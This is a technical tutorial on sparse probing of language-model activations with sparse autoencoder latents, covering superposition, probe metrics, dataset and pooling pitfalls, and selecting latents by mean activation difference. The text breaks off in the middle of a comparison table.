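# Sparse probing with sparse autoencoder latents: how it is done and what its accuracy shows

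## Sparse autoencoders, linear probes and the meaning of disentanglement

Sparse probing tests how well a simple classifier can predict a human-labeled concept, such as positive sentiment in a review or the programming language of a file, from a handful of a neural network's internal variables. Those variables may be the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that re-expresses the internal state of the first. The test then also evaluates the SAE, since a good one should have a few latents that track the concept closely. A high score may or may not show that the SAE has disentangled the concept from everything else in the network, depending on which of at least four meanings of "disentangled" is used.

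### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, researchers often read the activation from the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. They can also read it inside a layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP), where the individual numbers are called neurons.

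In language models, a single coordinate seems rarely to stand for one concept. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains this by supposing that a network stores a concept as a direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with any coordinate. The space has room for more of these directions than it has dimensions if the network can tolerate some overlap between them. Storing more concepts than dimensions in this way is called superposition.

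*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours in two dimensions. The directions for red, green and blue lie 120 degrees apart, and the amount of each colour is measured by projecting the activation onto its direction. When only red is present, at strength 1, the projections are 1 for red and −½ for each of the others, so setting negative values to zero gives the right answer. When red and green are both present, the projections are ½, ½ and −1, so both colours are still detected, but at half strength. When all three are present, the directions cancel and every projection is zero, so the scheme works only when few concepts occur together.

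Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence when they trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Real activations can hold far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. One direction per concept is still a simplification. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* notes that some interpretable concepts have a more complicated geometry.

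### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. It describes each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, which it picks from a large learned dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, give the basic version:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

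Here $x$ is the model's activation for one token. The first line is the encoder. Its matrix $W_E$ has one row per latent, and multiplying it by $x$ gives each latent a raw value, which the bias $b_E$ shifts. ReLU then replaces negative values with zero. The result, $h$, is the list of latent activations, and after successful training most of its entries are zero on any given token. The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_D$ is one latent's decoder direction, and the decoder sums these directions, weighted by the latents' activations, to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

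The third line is the loss that training minimises. Its reconstruction term is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Its sparsity term is the sum of the latent activations, so activating a latent lowers the loss only if it improves the reconstruction enough to offset the added penalty. The constant $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Training uses no labels, so any correspondence between latents and human concepts is a by-product.

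An SAE's width is its number of latents, which is usually much larger than the number of coordinates in $x$. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from about 4,000 to 65,000, while Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active on a token.

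L0 would also be the ideal penalty, but it is a count, so it provides no useful gradient for training. ReLU SAEs instead penalise the sum of the activations, which shrinks every active latent, including those that should be large. Several later designs avoid this problem.

- TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep the K largest latents on each token, which fixes L0 at K. (This K belongs to the autoencoder. The k of a sparse probe, the number of latents that the probe may read, is a separate choice.)
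- BatchTopK SAEs, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, apply the limit to a whole batch of activations, so that one token may use a single latent and another more than 80.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, set anything below it to zero, and penalise L0 itself with the help of an approximate gradient.
- Matryoshka SAEs have a nested, hierarchical design, with the aim of learning broad and narrow concepts at the same time.

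A low loss does not guarantee useful latents in any of these designs. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a separate latent for each possible activation. A researcher would learn nothing from such an SAE. Researchers therefore need a check other than the loss, and concepts that people have already labelled are an obvious candidate.

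### Linear probes and their scores

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts such a label from a weighted sum of internal variables. Logistic regression, the usual choice, turns the sum into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot z + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

The probe's input $z$ is the model's whole activation vector for a dense probe, or k selected latents for a sparse probe. Fitting means choosing the weights $w$ and the bias $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average over the training examples of −log of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The researcher then tests the probe on examples not used in fitting, usually counting a probability above 0.5 as a "yes".

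Suppose that k = 1, that the single latent roughly tracks positive sentiment, and that fitting gives $w = 2$ and $b = -2$. The probe then answers "positive" whenever the latent's activation exceeds 1. Ten held-out reviews might look like this:

| True label | Activation of the latent on each review |
|---|---|
| Positive (4 reviews) | 3.1, 2.4, 1.6, 0 |
| Negative (6 reviews) | 2.0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

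The probe gets three of the four positive reviews and five of the six negative ones right. Its accuracy, the share of correct answers, is 0.8. Its precision $P$, the share of its "positive" answers that are correct, is 0.75. Its recall $R$, the share of positive reviews that it finds, is also 0.75. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$ and is 0.75 as well.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. The table contains 24 pairs of one positive and one negative review. The positive review has the higher activation in 17 of them and ties in four, so the AUC is 19/24, or about 0.79. Ties matter more for SAE latents than for most variables because a latent is zero on most inputs, and a positive example with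 zero activation can at best tie with a negative one.

The measures can differ widely when the labels are unbalanced. A probe that labeled all ten reviews negative would have an accuracy of 0.6, an AUC of 0.5 and, by the usual convention, an F1 of 0. Accuracy therefore means little without the share of positive examples.

### From single neurons to a grade for autoencoders

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) proposed sparse probing as a way to study models. They trained probes for more than 100 concepts on the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each probe could use at most k neurons, and to compare model sizes they lowered k from 256 to 1. This limit helps locate a concept within the model. It also addresses an old worry about probing, that a powerful classifier might compute the concept itself from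 other information in the activation. A sparse probe has little capacity to do that because it only takes a weighted sum of a few numbers.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack: Case Studies with Sparse Probing" reports superposition in real models. In an early layer, three neurons each responded to the phrase "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. None of them detected the phrase reliably alone, but the sum of their activations separated it almost perfectly from the other word combinations observed. In the middle layers, some single neurons seemed dedicated to one context, such as French text or Go code. Setting a French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised its loss on French text by 8% on average and barely changed its loss on other text. In the largest model, the same kind of intervention raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%.

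Gurnee and colleagues relied mainly on F1, and used its two components, precision and recall, to diagnose what a neuron responds to. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things, while high precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower, such as French nouns rather than all French text. They cautioned that the method offers little insight into causes and depends heavily on the details of the labelled data.

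Gao and colleagues used sparse probing for a different purpose, to grade autoencoders. They reasoned that a good SAE should discover certain concepts, such as sentiment or the language of a text. They collected 61 binary classification tasks, fitted a one-latent logistic probe to every latent for every task, and recorded the lowest cross-entropy that any latent reached. The probes used each latent's value before the activation function, which can set it to zero. In their tests on GPT-4 autoencoders, the score improved during training, even though the training used no labels, and it was better than the score of probes on single coordinates of the residual stream. They also acknowledged the metric's main weakness, which is that it depends on the 61 concepts being natural ones for the model, so a poor score may result from the choice of concepts rather than from a flaw in the autoencoder.

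SAEBench turned the procedure into a standard test. Karvonen and colleagues ran it on more than 200 SAEs. They chose latents by the difference in mean activation between positive and negative examples, and used one, two or five of them in the probe. Sparse probing is one of the suite's eight metrics, and they list it under "concept detection", separately from the tests of "feature disentanglement". Yet they also introduce it as a check on whether an SAE "isolates" a concept, which is a stronger claim than a probe can support.

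### Four meanings of "disentangled"

The word is older than SAEs. Elhage and colleagues trace it to a position paper by Bengio and colleagues, who wanted representations that "disentangle the factors of variation" in data. For a labelled concept and the latents that a researcher has selected for it, that wish can come down to any of these properties:

- *Concentration*: a few latents suffice to predict the concept.
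- *Completeness*: the selected latents hold all that the representation says about the concept. Without them, a probe on the remaining latents would do no better than chance.
- *Isolation*: the selected latents hold nothing about other concepts.
- *Independent causal effect*: changing the selected latents changes how the model handles the concept and leaves the rest of its behaviour alone.

A sparse probe measures concentration directly, because its top-1 or top-5 accuracy is the share of correct predictions made from one or five latents. The calculation does not use the unselected latents, the other concepts in the text, or the model's output.

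A toy case makes the gap visible. Take reviews of books and films, half of each positive, and an SAE with two latents that matter:

| Review | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, book | 2 | 1 |
| Positive, film | 1 | 1 |
| Negative, book | 0 | 0 |
| Negative, film | 0 | 0 |

For the concept of positive sentiment, latent A has a mean activation of 1.5 on positive reviews and 0 on negative ones. The difference for latent B is only 1, so the usual selection rule picks A. A probe that classifies a review as positive when A is above 0.5 is correct every time, so concentration is perfect.

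Completeness fails because B still predicts sentiment without error after A is deleted. Isolation fails too, because a probe that predicts "book" when A is above 1.5 gets the topic right for 75% of the reviews, compared with 50% for guessing. A can also lack a causal effect on the expression of sentiment. Suppose that the decoder directions of A and B are perpendicular, and that the model's later layers base the probability of the next word "recommended" on B's direction and the probability of "chapter" on A's. Setting A to zero in a positive book review then makes "chapter" less likely but doesn't change the probability of "recommended", even though A has 100% top-1 accuracy for sentiment.

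Disentanglement makes high sparse-probing scores possible, which is why a high score looks like evidence of it. If every concept had its own latent, that latent would be enough to predict the concept. Lachapelle and colleagues have proved a general version of this, that disentangled representations allow sparse predictors to reach the optimal loss. But inferring disentanglement from a high score requires the converse, which the toy case shows is false.

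A low score is also ambiguous. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a label for living female soccer players. A model could have one clean neuron each for being alive, being female and playing soccer. Because the label combines all three concepts, a probe for it would do poorly with k = 1 and well with k = 3, even though nothing in the model is entangled.

Latents in real SAEs are rarely as contrived as A and B, and the sparsity penalty discourages plain duplicates. The properties still do not always occur together. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined SAEs on two small language models. They generated several hundred thousand sentences from a grammar, so they knew each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain. Most latents were informative about only one of these four concepts. This is evidence of isolation, but only from the other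 three concepts, since a latent may also encode others that nobody has labelled.

Concepts were less concentrated in single latents. On most types of SAE, the sparse probes kept improving until k reached about 10, and on ReLU SAEs they kept improving beyond that. Mueller and colleagues report this as low "completeness", which in their metrics measures whether a single latent predicts the concept. They then amplified the latent that best matched each concept. This usually strengthened the intended concept, but it often shifted unrelated ones too. They tested only four concepts, using sentences that they acknowledge are far simpler than ordinary text. If anything, that should have made selective control easier, yet latents that looked cleanly separated as predictors still failed to provide it.

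## Choosing the labelled data, the layer and the pooling

Before selecting any latents, the researcher has to choose labelled texts and negative examples, decide how to reduce each latent's activations across a text to one number, and pick a layer of the model and an SAE trained on it. A sparse probe's accuracy depends on these choices. SAEBench fixes most of them in advance, so its protocol is a convenient running example.

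### The tasks in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues take their labels from five existing datasets:

| Dataset | Texts | Label to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | Biographies from the web | Profession |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | Product category and, separately, sentiment |
| Europarl | Proceedings of the European Parliament | Language |
| GitHub | Source code files | Programming language |
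| AG News | News articles | Topic |

Karvonen and colleagues build 35 one-versus-rest tasks from these, each setting one class against the others in its group. For example, a probe might have to separate Python files from files in four other languages. Each task has 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples, and the model processes at most the first 128 tokens of each text. They mask the special tokens that mark the beginning or end of a text or pad it to a fixed length, because some published SAEs were not trained on them.

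Positive examples make up at least 20% of each task, which is each class's share in a group of five equal classes. Without a minimum like this, rare classes would be useless. *MultiContrievers* (2024) reports that Bias in Bios covers 28 professions, with professors and physicians accounting for a third of the biographies and rappers and personal trainers for 0.7%. A random sample of 4,000 biographies would contain at most about 28 rappers, so a probe for rappers that always predicted "no" would be right more than 99% of the time.

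Even if 20% of the examples are positive, always answering "no" gives an accuracy of 0.8. Most of the tasks are probably more balanced than that. *AbsTopK* (2025), which follows the same protocol, describes the subsets as balanced. Karvonen and colleagues also report an accuracy of only 0.65 for probes on single coordinates of the residual stream, which would be hard to explain if "no" were the right answer 80% of the time.

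The number of examples limits how small a difference between SAEs the test can detect. On one task with 1,000 test examples, an accuracy of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.013. Averaging over 35 tasks helps less than one might hope. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. He estimated that two single-run averages must differ by about 0.035 at k = 1, or 0.012 at k = 5, before the difference is reliable.

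Papers also count the tasks differently. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes the SAEBench test as 36 tasks from eight datasets, perhaps because Karvonen and colleagues draw several subsets from one source. SAEBench now includes a second version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, so "the SAEBench score" is ambiguous unless the paper names the version.

### From many tokens to one number

A review of 128 tokens has 128 activations per latent, one for each token, while its label applies to the review as a whole. Pooling reduces them to one number. If $h_{j,t}$ is the activation of latent $j$ on token $t$, and the text has $T$ tokens after masking, the three common choices are:

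$$\text{mean}_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{j,t}, \qquad \text{max}_j = \max_{t}\, h_{j,t}, \qquad \text{last}_j = h_{j,T}$$

SAEBench uses the mean. The mean equals the share of tokens on which the latent is active, multiplied by its average activation on those tokens, so it mixes how often a latent fires with how strongly. Three very different latents can end up with the same value:

| Activation over 128 tokens | Mean | Max | Last token |
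|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 on the 40th token, 0 elsewhere | 0.1 | 12.8 | 0 |
| 0.1 on every token | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 on the first 64 tokens, 0 elsewhere | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

Mean pooling can give the same value to a latent that fires strongly on a rare phrase and one that fires weakly throughout any French text, so a probe on the pooled values can't distinguish them. The mean also depends on the length of the text. A single activation of 12.8, with zeros on all other tokens, gives a mean of 0.1 in a text of 128 tokens but 0.64 in a text of 20.

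Max pooling preserves the strength of a single activation, but it is also sensitive to spurious ones. If a latent has a 1% chance of activating spuriously on each token, independently, the chance of at least one spurious activation in 128 tokens is $1 - 0.99^{128}$, or about 72%. The probe can still set its threshold above the spurious activations, but only if they are weaker than the real ones.

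In these models, each token's activation can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose last-token pooling in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* for this reason, and because most probing studies use it. The risk is that the last token's activation may not encode the information being probed for. For example, the activation on a review's final full stop may not encode the review's sentiment.

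Karvonen and colleagues run the SAE on each token and then pool the latent activations. Averaging the model's activations first could lose responses that occur on only a few tokens. For example, if a ReLU latent's value before the ReLU is 12.8 on one token and −1 on the other 127, its mean activation after the ReLU is 0.1. Averaging the model's activations first would give a value of about −0.9 before the ReLU, which the ReLU would turn into zero.

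Which pooling is suitable depends on where in a text the concept appears.

- Mean pooling suits properties of most of a text, such as its language, programming language or topic. It often suits sentiment too, when the opinion runs through the whole review.
- Max pooling suits something that may occur only once, such as a drug name or a threat.
- Last-token pooling suits questions about the text up to its end, such as whether an answer is correct. It also suits a phrase that ends there. Gurnee and colleagues used it for compound words such as "social security", cutting each example off right after the second word.

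When the label belongs to a known stretch of text, pooling over that stretch alone is often better. To probe for facts about people, Gurnee and colleagues used only the tokens of each person's surname, because first names indicate gender and other properties. They also warn that averaging over a whole French text makes a latent for French nouns look like a latent for French in general. Telling the two apart requires the activations on individual tokens.

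Karvonen and colleagues tried both mean and max pooling and kept the mean because it was slightly more accurate, and *AbsTopK* reports the same result. But nearly all of the 35 tasks concern properties of whole texts, so this is weak evidence about concepts that appear in one word. Pooling can matter much more in other comparisons. When Kantamneni and colleagues switched their SAE probes from last-token to max pooling, the share of datasets on which these beat a last-token dense probe rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. A comparison between two kinds of probe therefore has to use pooling that suits each of them.

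### What the labels let a probe exploit

A probe learns whatever separates the positive from the negative examples. This may be the concept the researcher had in mind or something that correlates with it in the dataset.

When the labels are programming languages, for example, a latent that responds only to the keyword "elif" could identify many Python files without representing Python in any broader sense. Files also often begin with a licence notice, and if some licences are more common in one language than in another, a latent for legal boilerplate helps the probe. The symbol that opens the notice is informative too, since comments start with "#" in Python and usually with "//" or "/*" in Java.

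For this reason Karvonen and colleagues drop the first 150 characters of each GitHub file, about 50 tokens. They took the idea from Gurnee and colleagues and call it a crude attempt to avoid licence headers. It is crude because many headers are longer than that and comments occur throughout a file. Gurnee and colleagues say that it does little to help with HTML and XML files, which can contain a lot of ordinary prose, and their accuracy was lowest on these two formats. They labelled files with a program that predicts a file's language, and kept only those it classified with more than 90% confidence. This avoids wrong labels but also removes ambiguous files, so the task is easier than recognising code in general.

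A better way to rule out a keyword detector is to look at tokens that several languages share. Many languages use the keyword "return", but Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that responded to it only in Go code, so the neuron must depend on context. Many of their code neurons did not activate inside comments, however, so even a neuron that clearly responds to code may not match the label "this file is written in Go" on every token.

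Sentiment is graded, but the task needs a yes or a no, so the result depends on how the researcher divides the ratings. Separating five-star from one-star reviews is fairly easy. If the negatives are all reviews with fewer than five stars, they include many four-star reviews full of praise, and a latent that tracks praise well will score worse. A review may also start with complaints and end with a recommendation, and the model never processes the recommendation if it comes after the 128th token.

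The product category also matters, because a word like "unpredictable" can praise a thriller's plot or criticize a printer. An SAE might have separate latents for praise of books and praise of electronics. Either latent alone would then do poorly on a mixed set of reviews, even if it accurately detected its own kind of praise.

The opposite error can occur when the categories differ in their share of positive reviews. Suppose that half of the reviews are about books and half about software, and that 70% of the book reviews but only 30% of the software reviews are positive. A latent that is active on every book review and no software review then predicts sentiment with 70% accuracy, even if it has nothing to do with opinion. Using the same share of positive reviews in every category avoids this. Amazon Reviews makes this possible because each review is labelled with both category and sentiment.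 *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) uses the two labels together for pairs of categories such as books and CDs, or software and electronics. In Bias in Bios, gender can similarly stand in for profession.

Some cues are unrelated to meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, and it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The probe read only the last token, which was more often a full stop in the AI texts and a space in the human texts. In their version of AG News, the same latent reached an AUC of about 0.99 for each of three topics, which a latent for a single topic could not do. They concluded that it was responding to text length. Truncating texts at 128 tokens, as SAEBench does, wouldn't remove this cue from texts shorter than the limit. A simple check is to train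 a classifier on the suspected cue alone, such as length, and see whether it does as well as the probe.

Wrong labels can also lower a good latent's measured accuracy. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The models' majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. If the majority votes were all correct, a latent that tracked grammaticality perfectly would have an accuracy of only 0.75 on the original labels. The models surely made some mistakes too, but several sentences labelled grammatical, such as "He will can go", are plainly ungrammatical.

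Many of these problems arise from the choice of negative examples. If a researcher probes for politicians using people's names, each labelled as a politician or not, a latent for politics in general might do as well as one for politicians. If the negatives are random words, a latent for people would be enough. Gurnee and colleagues, who give this example, recommend negatives that separate the concept from as many of its correlates as possible. For each compound word, they used 2,000 examples of the full phrase, 4,000 with only its first word and 4,000 with only its second.

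Even with carefully chosen negatives, a dataset can contain too few of the examples that would distinguish one feature from a similar one. One neuron predicted the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly sampled negatives to affect the score much. The same limit applies to SAEBench's Europarl texts, which all come from parliamentary proceedings, so a latent for French political speeches would score as well as a latent for French.

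### Which layer to read

SAEBench's main results come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. Its smaller model is Pythia-160M, for which it uses layer 8. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B because their dense probes did best there. In both cases, the researchers used the same layer of a given model for every task.

Using a fixed layer may put sparse probes at a disadvantage to dense ones. A model could represent a concept with one or two directions at some other layer, while the chosen layer has many features that are each only weakly correlated with the concept. A dense probe can combine all of these features, but a sparse probe can use only k of them.

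The choice of layer could have a large effect on top-1 accuracy. Suppose that 51 latents at the chosen layer each predict the concept correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors. A probe that reads one of them has 60% accuracy, a majority vote among five has 68%, and a vote among all 51 has about 93%. If another layer had a single latent with 90% accuracy, switching to that layer would raise top-1 accuracy by 30 points, but a dense probe's accuracy could rise only slightly.

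Real errors are rarely independent, and the effect may well be small in practice. But it biases results in one direction, and choosing the layer where dense probes do best adds to that bias. The objection is weaker when all the SAEs in a comparison use the same layer, as in SAEBench, though even then the scores may understate how concentrated a concept is elsewhere in the model.

A fair comparison lets each method use its own best layer for each task, chosen on validation data separate from the test set. Gurnee and colleagues searched all layers but reported the highest F1 on held-out data. The maximum of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so this slightly overstates the probe's performance. For SAEs, the search also takes a lot of compute, since every layer needs its own SAE.

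The right choice of pooling also depends on the layer. In tests on the first letter of a word, Karvonen and colleagues note that the model at some point moves this information to the final token of the prompt. In later layers, deleting latents on the original word no longer affects the answer. A probe on the word's activation in those layers might still detect the letter, even though the model no longer uses it from that position.

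A researcher should check that the model represents the concept before attributing a low score to the SAE. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* leaves out Amazon Reviews for Pythia-70M because even ordinary probes on that small model predicted the product category poorly. We would therefore not expect any SAE trained on that model to have a clean latent for product category.

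### Which autoencoder to use

The SAE has to match the model, the layer and the place within the layer from which the researcher takes activations. Several SAEs often match, and they differ in width, L0 and training data.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that width hardly mattered for their probes, while a higher L0 helped. Karvonen and colleagues found that the best L0 and the effect of width varied between layers, so a setting that works at one layer may not work at another. They recommend testing new SAE architectures at several values of L0 between 20 and 200, against otherwise comparable SAEs, so that researchers don't credit the architecture with a gain that comes from L0 alone.

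SAEs also need the same training data to be comparable. Karvonen and colleagues trained each of theirs on the same 500 million tokens from The Pile, a large text collection, in the same order. They warn against directly comparing them with Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for the same model, because it differs in training text, number of training tokens and passage length. The Pile includes Europarl and GitHub sections, so SAEs trained on it had many examples from which to learn latents for Swedish or PHP. An SAE trained mostly on English web pages might lack such latents whatever its architecture.

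The random starting point of SAE training also affects the results. Chanin trained four slightly different kinds of Matryoshka SAE from three random starting points each, and a different kind scored best on top-1 sparse probing for each starting point. *FaithfulSAE* (2025), which compares SAEs trained on different text collections, averages its results over several training runs for each collection. However, its classifiers use the SAE's whole reconstruction of the activation instead of a few selected latents, and these two kinds of "SAE probing" are easy to confuse. A score based on the whole reconstruction can show how much information survives in it, but not how concentrated that information is in a few latents.

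### A checklist before selecting latents

- Write down what counts as positive, including the cut-off for a graded concept such as sentiment, and report the share of positives.
- Choose negatives that share the most likely correlates with the positives, and balance known ones such as product category.
- Look for cues in headers, keywords, text length and final tokens, and check a sample of the labels by hand.
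- Pick the pooling according to where the concept appears in a text, and mask special tokens first.
- Confirm with a dense probe that the model represents the concept, then choose the layer on validation data, separately for each method.
- Record the SAE's width, L0 and training data, and test more than one SAE if the conclusion is about a type of SAE.

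## Selecting the top k latents by mean activation difference

After pooling, each labelled text is a row of numbers, one per latent, and the sparse probe can use only k of them. Testing every set of k latents is infeasible, since an SAE with 65,536 latents has about 10²² different sets of five. Researchers usually score each latent separately and keep the k with the best scores. The most common score is the mean activation difference, which is the latent's average activation on positive examples minus its average on negative ones.

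### The rule step by step

Let $z_{ij}$ be the pooled activation of latent $j$ on training text $i$. If $P$ is the set of $n_+$ positive texts and $N$ the set of $n_-$ negative ones, the difference for latent $j$ is:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i \in P} z_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{i \in N} z_{ij}$$

The selection then takes five steps:

1. Run the model and the SAE on every training text, and pool the activations to get $z_{ij}$.
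2. Average each latent over the positive texts and, separately, over the negative texts.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.
4. Sort the latents by the absolute value $|\Delta_j|$, largest first.
5. Keep the first k latents and ignore the rest, both when training the probe and when testing it.

Selecting latents by mean activation difference needs only two running sums per latent and no tuning. Karvonen and colleagues report that their whole sparse probing test takes about three minutes on one graphics card for an SAE with 16,000 latents, after 15 minutes of preparation that they can reuse for other SAEs. They call the rule "maximum mean difference". Its abbreviation, MMD, more often stands for maximum mean discrepancy, which is a different statistic.

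The ranking doesn't depend on k, so the top five latents always include the top one. If the top latent is a poor choice, it stays in the probe at every larger k.

### Signed or absolute differences

Descriptions of step 4 differ on whether to take the absolute value of the difference. Kantamneni and colleagues include it in their formula. Gurnee and colleagues describe the score as an absolute difference in their main text but omit the absolute value from the formula in their appendix.

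This matters when the best latent for detecting a concept responds to its opposite. In one task that Kantamneni and colleagues used, the probe had to predict whether a historical figure was male, and the best single latent responded to references to women. Such a latent should have a negative difference, which would put it near the bottom of a signed ranking, but a probe can still use it well by giving it a negative weight.

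In one-versus-rest tasks, ranking latents by absolute difference can select latents for the other classes. Suppose the positives are Python files and the negatives are split equally among Java and three other languages. A latent that fires at 8 on every Java file and on nothing else averages 2 on the negatives and 0 on the positives, so its difference is −2. A latent that fires at 1.5 on every Python file and on nothing else separates the classes perfectly, but its difference is only 1.5. The absolute ranking puts the Java latent first, although that latent can rule out only one of the four other languages.

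An absolute ranking is better for measuring how well k latents predict the label, and it selects the same latents if the researcher swaps "positive" and "negative". A signed ranking is better for testing whether the SAE has a latent that fires when the concept is present. Karvonen and colleagues use signed scores in another of their metrics because they want only latents that actively contribute to the target class, though those scores come from a trained probe. Papers should state which ranking they use, because the two can give different top-1 accuracies on the same SAE.

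### Keeping the test data out of the selection

Selecting latents is part of training the probe, even though it happens before any weights are fitted. If researchers include the test texts when calculating the differences, they will tend to select latents that happen to separate those texts, and the test accuracy will be too high. The more latents an SAE has, the more of them will separate a small sample by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues avoid inflating the test accuracy in this way by calculating the differences on the training prompts only.

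The same applies to any number used to rescale the latents, such as a standard deviation. Choosing between selection rules or SAEs requires a separate validation set. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that if they had trained probes on many SAEs and kept the one with the best test score, they could have wrongly concluded that SAEs beat other methods.

Related examples can also leak information from one set to the other. *ESSI* (2026), which uses sparse probes on image patches, puts all patches from an image on the same side of the split. For text, this would mean keeping passages from the same document together.

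### A case where the rule picks the wrong latent

Consider an invented dataset with 100 positive and 100 negative texts, and an SAE with three latents that have something to do with the concept:

| Latent | Activation when active | Positives on which it is active | Negatives on which it is active | Mean activation difference | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 90 | 5 | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 | 92.5% |
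| B | 10 | 40 | 10 | 4.0 − 1.0 = 3.0 | 65% |
| C | 9 | the same 40 as B | the same 10 as B | 3.6 − 0.9 = 2.7 | 65% |

The accuracies are for a probe that answers "positive" whenever the latent is active. With latent A, it is right on 90 positives and 95 negatives, or 185 of the 200 texts. With latent B, it is right on 40 positives and 90 negatives, or 130 texts.

The rule picks B first, so the top-1 accuracy is 65%. At k = 2 it adds C, which is active on exactly the same texts as B, so the accuracy stays at 65%. It adds A, which is right 92.5% of the time, only at k = 3. A researcher who stopped at k = 2 would mistake a failure of the selection rule for the lack of a good latent for this concept in the SAE.

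**Scale.** B ranks above A because it fires ten times as strongly. Multiplying a latent's activations by ten also multiplies its difference by ten, but doesn't change which texts it can be used to tell apart. The scale is partly a convention. In a ReLU SAE, doubling a latent's encoder weights and bias while halving its decoder vector doubles the mean activation difference and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Many SAEs fix the scale by giving every decoder vector a length of 1. The activation then measures how far the latent moves the reconstruction, but a latent can move the reconstruction a long way and still predict the label badly.

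Mean pooling makes the problem worse for latents that fire on few tokens. A latent that fires at 5 on one token in every positive text and never in a negative one predicts the label perfectly, but in texts of 128 tokens its difference is only 5/128, or about 0.04. A latent that fires at 2 on every token of 60% of the positive texts and 50% of the negative ones has a difference of 0.2, although its accuracy is 55%.

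The rule can select redundant latents because it scores each one separately, which is why it adds C after B. Exact copies like this are unlikely in a trained SAE, but several latents can respond to overlapping cues. The top-5 accuracy may then be little better than the top-1 accuracy, even if a different set of five latents would do much better.

Ranking latents by mean activation difference can miss a latent that is useful only in combination with another. Suppose latent D's activation is the number of exclamation marks in a review, plus 1 if the review contains praise, and latent E's activation is just the number of exclamation marks. All positive reviews and no negative ones contain praise, and in both classes the number of exclamation marks is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. D's mean activation differs by 1 between the classes, but a probe using D alone is only 55% accurate.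 E's mean activation is the same in both classes, so the rule ranks it last. Yet D minus E is 1 for every positive review and 0 for every negative one, so a linear probe using both latents classifies every review correctly.

**Small classes.** The average over a few texts is noisy. If $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are the variances of a latent's activation within the two classes, the standard error of its difference is:

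$$\sqrt{\frac{s_+^2}{n_+} + \frac{s_-^2}{n_-}}$$

For latent B the variances are 24 and 9, which gives a standard error of 0.57 with 100 texts in each class. With five positives and 195 negatives it would be 2.2, not much smaller than the difference of 3.0. The problem is worst for latents that fire rarely but strongly. A latent that fires at 20 on a random 5% of texts has a 23% chance of firing on at least one of five positives. If it does, its average is at least 4 on the positives and about 1 on the negatives, so it ranks far above A even though it is unrelated to the concept. This sampling error matters little in SAEBench, where each task has at least 800 positive training examples, but it matters a lot with very small training sets. Kantamneni and colleagues tested some with as few as two examples.

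### Other scores for single latents

The simplest repair is to divide the difference by the latent's standard deviation over all the training texts. The scale then cancels. AUC and mutual information, which measures how much knowing the latent's activation reduces uncertainty about the label, do not depend on the scale either. All three put A first:

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation difference | 0.85 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
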